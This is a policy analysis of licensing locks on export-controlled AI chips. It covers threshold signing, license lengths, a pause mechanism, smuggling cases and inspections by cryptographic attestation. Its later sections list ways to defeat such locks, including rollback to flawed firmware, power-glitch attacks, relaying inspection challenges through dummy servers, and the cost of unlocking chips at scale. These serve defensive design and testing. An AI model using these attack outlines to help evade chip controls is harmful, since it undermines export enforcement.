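In Petrie's scheme, the regulator would decide when to issue licenses and sign them, and the chipmaker would only distribute them. The chipmaker then couldn't approve a license by mistake, and the regulator wouldn't have to run much of the technical infrastructure. The scheme would still depend on the chipmaker's honesty, because the chipmaker signs the firmware that checks the licenses. Petrie warns that an employee could introduce a backdoor.

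Joint control of licensing by several states might appeal to a buyer in Malaysia who worries that the United States could withhold licenses during a trade dispute. The states would first have to agree on who may use the chips. A group of allied exporters might manage that, but a group in which China had a veto could hardly enforce controls directed at China.

### Dividing and protecting the keys

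To guard against theft of the authorizer's private key, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds.

If a license needs approval from any two of three regulators, the simplest method is to give each regulator its own key pair. The chip stores all three public keys and accepts a license with any two valid signatures. This needs no new cryptography, but checking a second signature takes extra time or circuitry, which matters if thousands of blocks on the chip each check licenses.

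The regulators could instead divide one private key into three shares. Suppose the key is the number 7. A dealer draws the line *y* = 7 + 5*x* and gives each regulator one of its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, which is the line's value at *x* = 0, but a line through only one of the points could have any value there. Real schemes use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. In threshold signing, two regulators use their shares to produce a signature without assembling the key, and the chip checks that one ordinary signature against one public key.

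If a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing any particular share, and the thefts are independent, the chance of obtaining at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

The same calculation applies to outages. If each regulator is offline 1% of the time, at least two of the three will be offline at once about 0.03% of the time. Requiring all three signatures would make theft even harder, but licensing would stop about 3% of the time. These figures are too optimistic if the regulators all use the same equipment, since one flaw could expose every share.

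Each regulator should keep its key or share in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages internally and doesn't release the key. An intruder who takes over the computer connected to the module might still get it to sign false licenses. The module should therefore limit how many licenses it signs per day, require two employees to approve unusual batches, and record every signature in a log that the other regulators can inspect. If the log contains more signatures than there were approved requests, someone has misused the key.

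Giving each batch of chips its own key would limit the damage if a key were stolen. With a million chips in 100 batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 of them. But 10,000 H100s can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, so a batch that size is dangerous if the chips are all in one building. Spreading each batch across many customers would be safer, because a thief with one key could then unlock only a few chips at any site. The keys also need separate storage, or the same break-in could expose them all. Batch keys are easiest to manage when the chip stores the public key in firmware or fuses. A key wired into the circuit, as *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes, could require a change to the manufacturing masks for every batch.

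### How long a license should last

A short license makes a diverted chip stop working sooner. It also limits how old the authorizer's evidence can become, which matters because a chip that passes a location check can be on a ship the next day. A long license requires less administration and makes an outage at the authorizer less disruptive.

The table compares four license lengths for a fleet of 100,000 chips, assuming renewals are spread evenly over time and owners hold no spare licenses. The last column shows how much work 10,000 H100s could do if someone diverted them just after renewal and ran them at 40% of their dense 16-bit speed.

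| License length | Licenses signed per day | Chips stopped by a two-day outage | Work left to 10,000 diverted chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100,000 | all | 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 7 days | about 14,300 | 29% | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 30 days | about 3,300 | 7% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 183 days | about 550 | 1% | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Daily licenses look too fragile for anything but a trial, while half-yearly ones would let a diverted cluster exceed the AI Act's threshold six times over. If owners renewed weekly licenses three days early, a two-day outage wouldn't stop anyone's chips, but diverted chips could run for up to three more days. Chips with few spare fuses for recording used licenses may not be able to use the shorter license periods.

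The authorizer can set different terms for different owners. A cloud company that passes regular inspections could get monthly licenses, while a new customer in a country with frequent diversion could start with weekly ones. Petrie would set the number of licenses per chip to reduce the burden on owners while keeping the ability to halt chips in an emergency.

### Renewals as an international pause button

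Such an emergency could also arise without smuggling. Petrie suggests that regulators could delay licenses more broadly if they detected very dangerous capabilities in an advanced AI system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* extends this idea to an international "pause button" for training dangerously powerful AI. Offline licensing is one of its technical tools, and the authorizer would trigger the pause by no longer signing licenses.

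The pause would take effect gradually. With weekly licenses and no spares, half the chips would stop within three and a half days and the rest by the end of the week. In that time, 100,000 H100s could still perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Any stockpiled licenses would delay the pause further.

Stopping all renewals would also shut down chips used for weather forecasting and existing AI services. To pause only the training of new models, the authorizer would need reliable evidence about workloads, which is the hardest kind to get.

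The signing rule determines who can impose a pause. Under a two-of-three rule, any two members can stop licensing by refusing to sign, but one can't. In a body of nine with a two-thirds rule, six members must sign, so four can impose a pause.

A global pause would need China's participation, but the export controls are meant to keep advanced chips out of China. To serve both purposes, every license could require two signatures, one from the export authorizer and one from an international body. The international body could then pause the chips by withholding its signature, but it couldn't license a smuggled chip on its own. This wouldn't affect chips without the lock, including those already in use and any from manufacturers outside the agreement.

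## What happens when a chip is smuggled

On December 3, 2026, NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes people are smuggling computers containing his company's chips. The Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* reports that he called the supply chain "complicated and vast" and spoke of "sources of leakages" along it. He also said that NVIDIA had never knowingly diverted anything. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that the chips reach China through "our customers' customers' customer". The admission carries some weight because NVIDIA has a commercial reason to play smuggling down, but Huang gave no figure for how much occurs.

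### How many chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published the most detailed public estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (A newer B200 chip counts as more than two H100-equivalents.) The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

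Epoch AI estimated this quantity from both ends of the smuggling route. At the supply end, it added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, discounted them for errors, and scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. The result depends most on the scaling, for which Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. At the Chinese end, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells and added a share for buyers who bypass dealers, which gave 700,000.

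The combined range is narrower than either original range because Epoch AI averaged the two. That is reasonable only if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons, but some of the same cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

Other evidence is consistent with smuggling on this scale but is no stronger. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called the data patchy and likely unreliable. A later analysis on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, although trade statistics don't show which chips were in the servers.

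### What is alleged and what is proven

The public allegations in Epoch AI's database add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that total, and neither has been proven in court.

| Case | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | about 80,000 | Indictment |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | Gap between imports and an inspection count |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal |

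The Super Micro case matters most for designing a lock because it involves deceiving inspectors. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors accuse three people, including a co-founder of an American server maker, of arranging for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. A shipping firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

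Prosecutors say that when the server maker audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, the auditors saw some of the thousands of "dummy" servers the defendants had set up, which were non-working replicas of machines that had already left. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates a later Commerce Department inspection to December 2025. Before that inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the dummies. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. The defendants are presumed innocent.

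Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, identifies the indictment's unnamed buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company. Officials argue that NVIDIA should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts of data center space its purchases required. That figure is plausible, since 80,000 chips alone would need 76 megawatts if half were B200s drawing 1,200 watts each and half were H100s drawing 700. NVIDIA replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity for America and that servers help such companies raise money for data centers.

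The Megaspeed case is weaker as evidence. Epoch AI quotes reporting that the Singapore company imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs and that NVIDIA's staff could account for about 86,000 of them. The other 50,000 might be in China or in a warehouse nobody visited, and Epoch AI's model allows that none were smuggled. Huang testified that NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but also that someone had blocked some inspections and that NVIDIA had stopped selling to the company. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) quotes the department's reason as a "significant risk" of diversion, a lower standard than proof. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

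### One shipment through the lock

Suppose a front company in Malaysia buys 1,000 H100s with a working usage limit, renews their licenses, and ships them to China the next day. If the authorizer issues no more licenses, the new owner has only what is left. At 40% of its dense 16-bit speed, each chip does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so with 30-day licenses the shipment can still do at most about

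1,000 × 3.4 × 10¹⁹ × 30 ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP,

a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. With 7-day licenses, the figure is about 2.4 × 10²³.

Stored licenses add to the total. With three spares per chip, the limit suggested earlier, 30-day licenses would give the smuggler 120 days of use and about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Seven-day licenses would give him 28 days and just under 10²⁴ FLOP. A slow journey would not reduce these totals, because Petrie's licenses have no expiry date.

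The design can also work against the smuggler. In Petrie's version, a chip loses its current allowance when it loses power, so chips that travel switched off arrive with only their stored licenses. A smuggler who knew this would wait to load the newest license until the chips were in their new racks. With an odometer that keeps its reading without power, he wouldn't need to wait.

The lock would also greatly raise the hourly price of computing on a smuggled chip. One alleged deal in Epoch AI's database involved about 5,600 H100s for $140 million, or $25,000 each. Over five years of continuous use, that is 57 cents an hour. If the chip stops after 30 days, it is about $35 an hour. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and few buyers would probably pay that premium for a month of computing.

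### A front company that keeps applying

Nothing in the lock makes renewals stop when the chips leave Malaysia, although the example has so far assumed that they do. The front company bought the chips, so it has their device IDs and appears in the registry as their owner. When the licenses run low, it applies as usual and gives the address of its warehouse. The authorizer signs the new licenses, and the front company emails them to China, where the chips accept them because the signatures are genuine. A design that uses nonces changes little, because the operator in China can email the nonces to Malaysia before the front company applies.

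Petrie recognizes that smuggled chips would need false license applications. This may be only a small obstacle for people who already forge paperwork, since a monthly renewal would add one more form to falsify. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants and the buyer's executives produced false records to show that the buyer was the end user.

If *N* chips each do *r* FLOP a day, the authorizer keeps renewing for *D* days after the diversion, and the owner then has *L* days of licensed use left, the total work is

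*W* = *N* × *r* × (*D* + *L*).

License length affects only *L*. In the Super Micro case, about 300 days passed between the alleged shipments of spring 2025 and the charges the following year. If an authorizer had taken that long to stop renewing licenses, 1,000 diverted H100s could have done about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 30-day licenses and 1.0 × 10²⁵ with weekly ones, a reduction of only 7%. Keeping the 30-day licenses but detecting the diversion in 60 days instead of 300 would have reduced the total by almost three-quarters.

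Deactivation therefore depends on somebody noticing the diversion. Epoch AI assumes that only about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected. If licensing did not improve that rate, and every front company kept applying for licenses, about three-quarters of the diverted computing power would stay in use.

Both of those conditions are probably too pessimistic. Today a front company can close once the chips have shipped. With a lock, it would have to stay in business for as long as the chips were in use, file new false statements every month, and be ready for inspections. The buyer would depend on it throughout and might have to keep paying it. This would be awkward for a large operation and probably unworkable for the small dealers in Epoch AI's sources, many of whom handle a few dozen chips a month.

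Late discoveries would also be more useful. Epoch AI points out that when investigators catch a repeat offender, they learn about the offender's earlier deals. At present, that knowledge helps recover few chips. NVIDIA's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed, like the Entity List, restricts future purchases but leaves chips already delivered running. An authorizer could refuse renewals for every chip the offender had ever bought, and those chips would stop, wherever they were, once their current licenses and any spare licenses ran out.

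An authorizer can spot some warning signs without visiting a site. Electricity use is hard to hide, and a company that requests licenses for 80,000 chips but uses two megawatts of power, far too little to run them all, would be suspicious. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An authorizer could compare those figures with the registry. Location checks would also help at sites with a network connection.

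### Inspecting chips instead of labels

A small random sample is often enough to expose a theft. As worked out earlier, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of exposing a theft of 5% of the chips. If a fraction *f* is missing, an inspector needs roughly 3 ÷ *f* checks for the same confidence, so about 300 if 1% of the chips are missing. Larger thefts take fewer checks to find. If the 50,000 GPUs that NVIDIA couldn't account for at Megaspeed had really been missing, seven random checks from the list of 136,000 would have had a 96% chance of exposing it.

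Repeated inspections make the smallest thefts easier to detect. If ten of 10,000 chips are gone, one sample of 60 will probably miss the theft, but twelve monthly visits, each with a fresh sample, have about an even chance of finding it.

The arithmetic assumes the inspector can tell a chip from a replica. If the indictment is accurate, most of the servers OBON bought had left for China, and their serial-number labels were on dummies. An inspector who could recognize a dummy would have needed about five checks to find one. An inspector who only read serial numbers could have examined every box in the warehouse and found nothing wrong.

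He should therefore test each chip's cryptographic identity, using its attestation key. In Petrie's account, the manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public keys. An inspection could go like this:

1. After the inspector arrives, his computer picks 60 device IDs at random from the registry.
2. The owner shows him the server that contains each chip. The inspector disconnects it from the network and plugs in his own laptop.
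3. The laptop sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it with its private key.
4. The laptop checks the signature against the public key on record for that ID.

A non-working replica fails at step 3, regardless of what is printed on its sticker. One working chip can't substitute for another either, because it can't produce the other chip's signature.

The inspector must disconnect the server from the network. Otherwise the owner could hide a small computer in a dummy server, forward the inspector's random number to the real chip in China, and return a genuine signature a few hundredths of a second later. The inspector should also watch for radio links or time the replies. The owner could still cheat by breaking the chip's physical security and extracting its keys.

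Chips fail even in honest data centers, and a dead chip can't sign anything, so an owner who had sold 500 chips might claim that they had all failed. Most of the incentive to do this disappears if the registry retires any chip reported dead and the authorizer never licenses it again. The owner would then have to either admit that a chip is gone or report it dead and end its licenses.

When a check fails, the inspector knows only a few of the missing IDs. If 500 of 10,000 chips were missing, a sample of 60 would find about three. Petrie suggests that the regulator stop issuing licenses for the missing chips, but it must first identify the rest. To do so, it could withhold renewals for the whole site until every chip has answered a challenge in front of an inspector. Software could challenge thousands of chips in an afternoon, so an owner with nothing missing should lose little time. The regulator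 should also withhold renewals when an owner refuses an inspection, because otherwise an owner with missing chips would do best to refuse.

### Chips the lock would not reach

None of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate has a usage limit. Their owners in China have no reason to install one, and updating chips already sold is hard even when the owner cooperates. At 40% utilization, 660,000 H100-equivalents could together do more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day, although they are scattered among many owners. A lock introduced now would only slow the growth of that stock. The existing chips would gradually matter less as they wore out and newer models outpaced them.

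Chinese companies can also rent export-controlled chips remotely, without smuggling them. A company might rent time on chips in Malaysia, send its data over the internet and download the trained model. The chips stay with their registered owner at their registered address, so they pass every location check and inspection, and their licenses are renewed on schedule. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes this computing. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) cites an Institute for Progress projection that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, raised the practice at the start of Huang's hearing (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A lock that worked well against smuggling would probably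 push more Chinese customers toward renting.

For years, renting computing power to companies in China and other restricted countries was mostly legal. BIS had advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule of November 2026 changed that for large customers. For companies based in restricted countries, it sets a limit of 12 million points of total processing performance, counted at one data center or across several that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data center later starts renting them to such companies.

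Twelve million points is about 750 H100s, which would take about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization. A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centers and stay under the limit at every one, though training a single large model that way would be hard.

A usage license could enforce limits like these if its terms covered the chip's users as well as its owner. Export licenses already contain such terms. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) reports that under the January 2026 policy on sales to China, the importer must vet its customers and keep prohibited ones from using the chips remotely. An authorizer could ask a cloud company for its customer records at each renewal and refuse to renew the license if it found a prohibited customer.

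The refusal would have to cover more than the chips that tenant was using. Each license is for a specific chip, so if the authorizer withheld licenses for only the 1,000 chips on which it found the tenant, the cloud company could move the tenant to 1,000 others the same day. The authorizer would have to withhold licenses for enough of the company's chips to make the tenant not worth keeping, and other customers would lose computing time.

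## Testing the security assumptions

Withholding a license accomplishes nothing if the chip's new owner can run the chip without one. Whether that is possible depends on eight assumptions about the chip, its maker and the people who hold the signing keys. The table's last column shows how far a single successful attack could spread.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Chips that one success could free |
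|---|---|---|
| Only approved firmware runs | The owner loads firmware with no license check | Every chip with the same flaw |
| Nobody can reset used licenses or counters | One license lasts forever | One if it takes delicate hardware work, thousands if it doesn't |
| Each chip's identity is unique | Many chips run on one license | Every chip that accepts the copied identity |
| The meter sees all work | The chip does more work than its license allows | One if someone has to cut a wire, all of them if a program can avoid the meter |
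| Nobody can separate the stop from useful logic | The chip keeps working with no allowance | One if someone has to edit circuits, all of them if software can avoid the stop |
| Signing keys stay secret | A thief signs his own licenses or firmware | Every chip that trusts the key |
| Manufacturing adds no backdoor | Anyone who knows the backdoor can skip the lock | A whole production run |
| The random numbers and algorithms are sound | An attacker reuses or forges licenses | Every chip with the same circuit |

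### Defenses and tests

Secure boot and rollback protection defend against unapproved firmware, but they can still let a chip run a flawed version that the maker has signed. Petrie points out that a chip will accept any signed version above its recorded minimum. Suppose the maker releases version 5 with a flaw in the license check and fixes it in version 6. A smuggled chip whose minimum is still version 4 can load version 5 forever. The maker therefore has to test each version thoroughly before signing it. Testers should try to start sample chips with altered, outdated and debugging firmware, including while disturbing the power supply. After an update, an attested report should confirm that the chip's minimum version has gone up.

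Usage counters and records of used licenses depend on memory that cannot return to an earlier state. Testers can cut the power thousands of times and check that the memory never reverts. If 3,000 cuts at random moments cause no failure, the failure rate for such cuts is probably below 0.1%. But an attacker would time the cuts deliberately, a risk O'Gara and colleagues warn designers about. The test should therefore concentrate on the brief period when the chip saves a new value.

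Two chips with random IDs can share an ID by accident, though longer IDs make this less likely. If a million chips each picked a random 32-bit number, about 116 pairs would match. With 64 bits, the chance of even one match is about one in 37 million. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that each chip also generate its own private key, because a key that the factory creates and copies onto the chip could leak. Testers can read the ID and public key of every chip in a batch, look for duplicates, and then try to change the ID on a few.

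Testers can check a meter by running programs whose operation count they know in advance. Some of these programs should be unusual, since ordinary training software wouldn't reveal that the meter misses a number format or a group of cores. The main proposed defense is to compare several meters. The path from the meter to the part of the chip that signs its reports also needs protection, because a count corrupted before signing would still carry a valid signature.

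The mechanism that stops the chip may be the least developed part of the firmware design. Petrie writes only that defenses against disabling it will depend on how the manufacturer builds it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* makes more specific proposals, which are to place the license check among useful circuits, give each block several counters so that one edit isn't enough to defeat it, and put some blocks in hard-to-reach layers of the memory stack.

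That paper states in one passage that an attacker must defeat every block and in another that a majority is enough. The difference matters because chipmakers routinely sell chips with a few faulty cores switched off, and an attacker might likewise abandon part of a chip and use the rest. Before manufacture, designers can simulate a chip on which some blocks have run out of allowance and measure how much useful work it can still do.

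Shared signing and secure storage protect the authorizer's private key, and the manufacturer's firmware key needs the same protection. Security testers can try to trick or hack either organization into signing something false. The organizations should also rehearse replacing a stolen key on chips in lawful use and time how long it takes. Smuggled chips would keep accepting the stolen key, since their owners have no reason to install the replacement.

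Most secure hardware on sale relies on the manufacturer being honest. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) makes this point about trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor that keep data secret from the computer's operator, and adds that current TEEs are not secure against physical attack. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes looking for backdoors in AI chips by auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a sample of manufactured chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip's growing complexity makes it harder both for an attacker to find the security circuits and for an inspector to find a malicious change.

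Random number generators are difficult to verify. Testers can collect numbers from many chips at high and low temperatures and voltages and look for repeats and patterns. Good results would rule out most faulty generators but not a rigged one, whose output can look random to everyone except its designer. Blocks that don't use random numbers defend against a rigged generator. Tests also can't prove that a signature algorithm is unbreakable, which is another reason to mix several types of block on each chip.

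### What it costs to unlock 10,000 chips

Petrie prioritizes stopping attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. A laboratory that spends months unlocking a single H100 gains little, because one chip at 40% utilization would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

Rohlf (2024) is skeptical of these locks, which he compares to digital copy protection, and argues that the cost of an attack should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. A lock with the same software flaw on every chip fails this test because an attacker has to find the flaw only once. The cost could be much higher if the attacker has to extract a different key from each chip with custom equipment.

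Suppose a smuggler buys *N* locked chips at a price *P* each. He spends *F* on developing an attack and *c* on applying it to each chip, and a fraction *p* of the chips still work afterward. Each working chip has then cost him

(*P* + *c* + *F* ÷ *N*) ÷ *p*.

The attack is profitable if this is less than the black-market price. In the alleged deal mentioned earlier, H100s sold for $25,000 each. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so $15,000 is a reasonable assumption for *P*. The other inputs in the table are invented.

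| Attack | Development cost | Cost per chip | Chips that survive | Cost per working chip (100 chips) | Cost per working chip (10,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared firmware flaw | $20 million | $10 | 100% | $215,000 | $17,000 |
| Stolen signing key | $50 million | $0 | 100% | $515,000 | $20,000 |
| Physical changes to each chip | $5 million | $20,000 | 70% | $121,000 | $51,000 |

The physical attack is the cheapest way to unlock 100 chips but by far the most expensive way to unlock 10,000. Only the attacks using the shared flaw and the stolen key cost less than the black-market price, and only for 10,000 chips. At these prices, a smuggler who ruins more than 40% of the chips while trying to unlock them loses money even if the attack itself is free.

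If the lock worked well, locked chips might sell for very little in China, which would leave attackers more money for unlocking them. If locked chips sold for $2,000 each, the physical attack on 10,000 chips would cost about $32,000 per working chip. That is still too much at today's black-market price, but the lock would probably make unlocked chips scarcer and more expensive.

Some attackers don't need to make a profit. The secret non-state project in *Embedded Off-Switches* has $1 billion for 10,000 chips, so it could spend four times the black-market price on each one. Even a commercial smuggler could justify spending $1 billion to find a shared flaw if he could use it on enough chips. With a margin of $10,000 per chip, he would break even at 100,000. Epoch AI's central estimate of the capacity smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is more than six times that.

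Time also limits physical attacks. If each chip needs a week on a specialized machine, an attacker needs about 190 machines to finish 10,000 chips in a year. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI accelerators last around three years, so a slow attack might unlock many of them only near the end of their useful lives. They also suggest varying the chip designs. If ten equally common designs had independent security circuits, exploiting a flaw in one would unlock only a tenth of the chips.

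Simple hardware work can be done at scale, however. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. Taking cards apart and reassembling them is much easier than editing circuits inside a chip, but it shows that a lock isn't safe just because defeating it takes manual labor. O'Gara and colleagues propose pairing components so that each part works only with the parts it was paired with.

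Self-destruction is a weak deterrent against a well-funded attacker. Ruining 1,000 chips at $15,000 each while learning how to avoid the sensors would cost $15 million, or 1.5% of a $1 billion budget.

### Can the lock withstand a state?

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper with it. They call it tamper-resistant if tampering is too expensive for some of those attackers but not all. By these definitions, a chip could be tamper-proof when the only relevant attackers are resellers, then become tamper-resistant when a state is added to them.

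*Embedded Off-Switches* makes the strongest case that a chip could hold out against a very capable attacker. It proposes thousands of separate blocks on each chip that each check for a license, so an attacker would have to repeat an unreliable attack thousands of times per chip. Disturbing the power supply at the right instant might get the attacker past one check, but the blocks could make their checks at random times, and detectors could reset a block's allowance when they sensed a disturbance. A focused ion beam can cut and rebuild tiny circuits, but most common versions of the tool can't resolve the smallest features of modern AI chips.

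Rohlf is less confident. He expects a state that can acquire many of the chips to overcome most hardware defenses, and he thinks the implementation would have to be nearly perfect to have long-term value. O'Gara and colleagues report that the electron microscopes and ion beams used in attacks are getting cheaper, and that chipmakers keep improving their methods of finding faults in their own products. Attackers can use those methods too.

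Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Commercial companies would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and license checks. Well-funded groups outside government could also use selected physical attacks. States have specialized laboratories and could take a chip apart or alter its circuits. But Ansari agrees with Petrie that not even a state could plausibly alter thousands of chips one at a time. He considers a backdoor in the supply chain the more serious threat from states, since it could affect a whole production run. Redundancy would not help if every block contained the same backdoor.

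He also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for a secure block. He says experience with smart cards and payment terminals shows that it takes space to defend against power disturbances and against attacks that deduce secrets from a circuit's power use. Hiding secrets matters less in Petrie's main design, whose blocks hold only a public key, so the objection is more serious for the blocks that store secret keys. There is room for larger blocks, though, since tripling the size of all 10,000 would raise their share of an H100's transistors only from 0.5% to 1.5%.

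In April 2026, Ansari rated how ready each part of such a system was. Parts rated "currently deployable" have functional prototypes or production systems, while "near-term" parts still need engineering but no fundamental research. Parts rated "requires R&D" have no working prototype, and "speculative" parts have no clear path to one.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
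| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Attestation built on today's commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists states with physical access | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering of FLOP | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switch | Requires R&D |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative |

So the evidence an authorizer would use is closer to ready than the lock. Ansari based the ratings on his own reading of published work rather than a survey of experts, and he acknowledges that secret or proprietary projects may be further along. His rating for location checks may already be too low, given NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence. The low ratings for the meter and off-switch are harder to dispute, because nobody has published results from a physical attack on FlexHEG or the embedded blocks.

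Ansari concludes that designers should aim for tamper evidence rather than absolute tamper-proofing, at least against states. He bases this on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. Against companies and other non-state groups, he would settle for making evasion more expensive than compliance.

Tamper evidence suits a treaty because member states admit inspectors and have something to lose if the inspectors find a damaged chip. It does much less against smuggling, because no inspector will visit an unregistered data center in China. Ansari's cost standard is better suited to stopping smuggling, but it may not be enough if the chips end up in a state laboratory. Petrie's redundancy therefore seems the better goal for exports with a high risk of diversion, although a firmware lock with inspections will be available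 sooner.

### The record of comparable locks

NVIDIA sold gaming cards in 2021 and 2022 with a limiter that slowed cryptocurrency mining, and by mid-2022 outsiders had restored full mining speed. Petrie expects a license check to be simpler to build than the limiter because it doesn't have to recognize what the chip is computing. But a simpler mechanism wouldn't necessarily be harder to break.

In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated physical attacks that broke protections in confidential-computing hardware from leading chipmakers. Ansari notes that such systems generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. The design of a usage limit has to account for these attacks.

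Ansari also sees a warning in the history of Intel's SGX, an older type of TEE that researchers repeatedly found new ways to break. By contrast, Rohlf acknowledged in 2024 that the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, had largely held up in recent years. But he expects people to invest far more in defeating export controls than in unlocking phones. Apple can also send fixes to phone owners who want them, while a smuggler will refuse any update unless his licenses require it.

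These cases suggest that a maker's confidence is poor evidence of security, and that ordinary commercial motives can be enough for someone to break a lock on a mass-market chip. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because locks that nobody breaks attract little attention.

### A test plan

Testing should start before manufacture, while mistakes are easy to fix. Petrie wants reviewers from outside the chip industry, because a manufacturer may care more about keeping costs low and avoiding disruption to customers than about security. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an overview of flexHEG, argues that all parties could trust such devices only if they were fully open source and auditable. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the manufacturer publishes how the mechanism works but not the rest of the chip's design.

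The reviewers can check the layout for paths that bypass the security blocks. For small, critical parts such as the license check, they can also use formal verification, which mathematically proves that a design meets its specification under stated conditions. Before attacking a finished chip, they can load some of the circuits onto FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable logic, and attack those. O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with FPGAs if AI chip designers won't cooperate. These tests would expose errors in the logic but reveal little about how well the finished chip resists physical attack.

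Once sample chips exist, outside teams should try to unlock them. CNAS proposes that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency run adversarial testing and pay rewards for reported flaws, perhaps starting with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of today's AI chips. The prize could start before a lock is finished, and a firmware version of the lock would rely on those same features.

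There is no agreed standard for tests this demanding. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked specifications for top-tier adversarial testing second among the most cost-effective priorities for AI security. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such testing. They disclosed this conflict of interest, and independent reviewers examined the paper with it in mind.

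NIST's *Metrics and Methodology for Hardware Security Constructs* (2025) could help testers decide where to begin. It counts how many hardware weaknesses each attack can exploit and how many attacks each weakness allows. Neither count measures what an attack costs, so testers would have to record that themselves.

After unlocking its first chip, the team should attack another 100 and record the money, time and breakage, because a test that stopped at the first success would miss the most important figures. In the formula above, the work leading to the first success measures *F*, and the next 100 chips measure *c* and *p*. If 70 of those 100 survived, the true survival rate would probably be between 60% and 78%. That range is just narrow enough to place the rate above 60%, the level at which the smuggler in the example could break even if the attack were free.

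If the team fails, it should publish how much it spent. A failed $5 million attempt is fairly good evidence that the protections would withstand a reseller with a similar budget, but weak evidence that they would withstand a $1 billion project.

An independent body should choose chips at random from finished shipments. Specialists would take them apart layer by layer and compare images of the circuits with the approved layout. If every chip has a backdoor, one sample is enough to find it, provided the specialists recognize it. If only 1% of the chips have it, they need about 300 samples, by the same arithmetic as for missing chips. At $15,000 each, those chips alone would cost $4.5 million.

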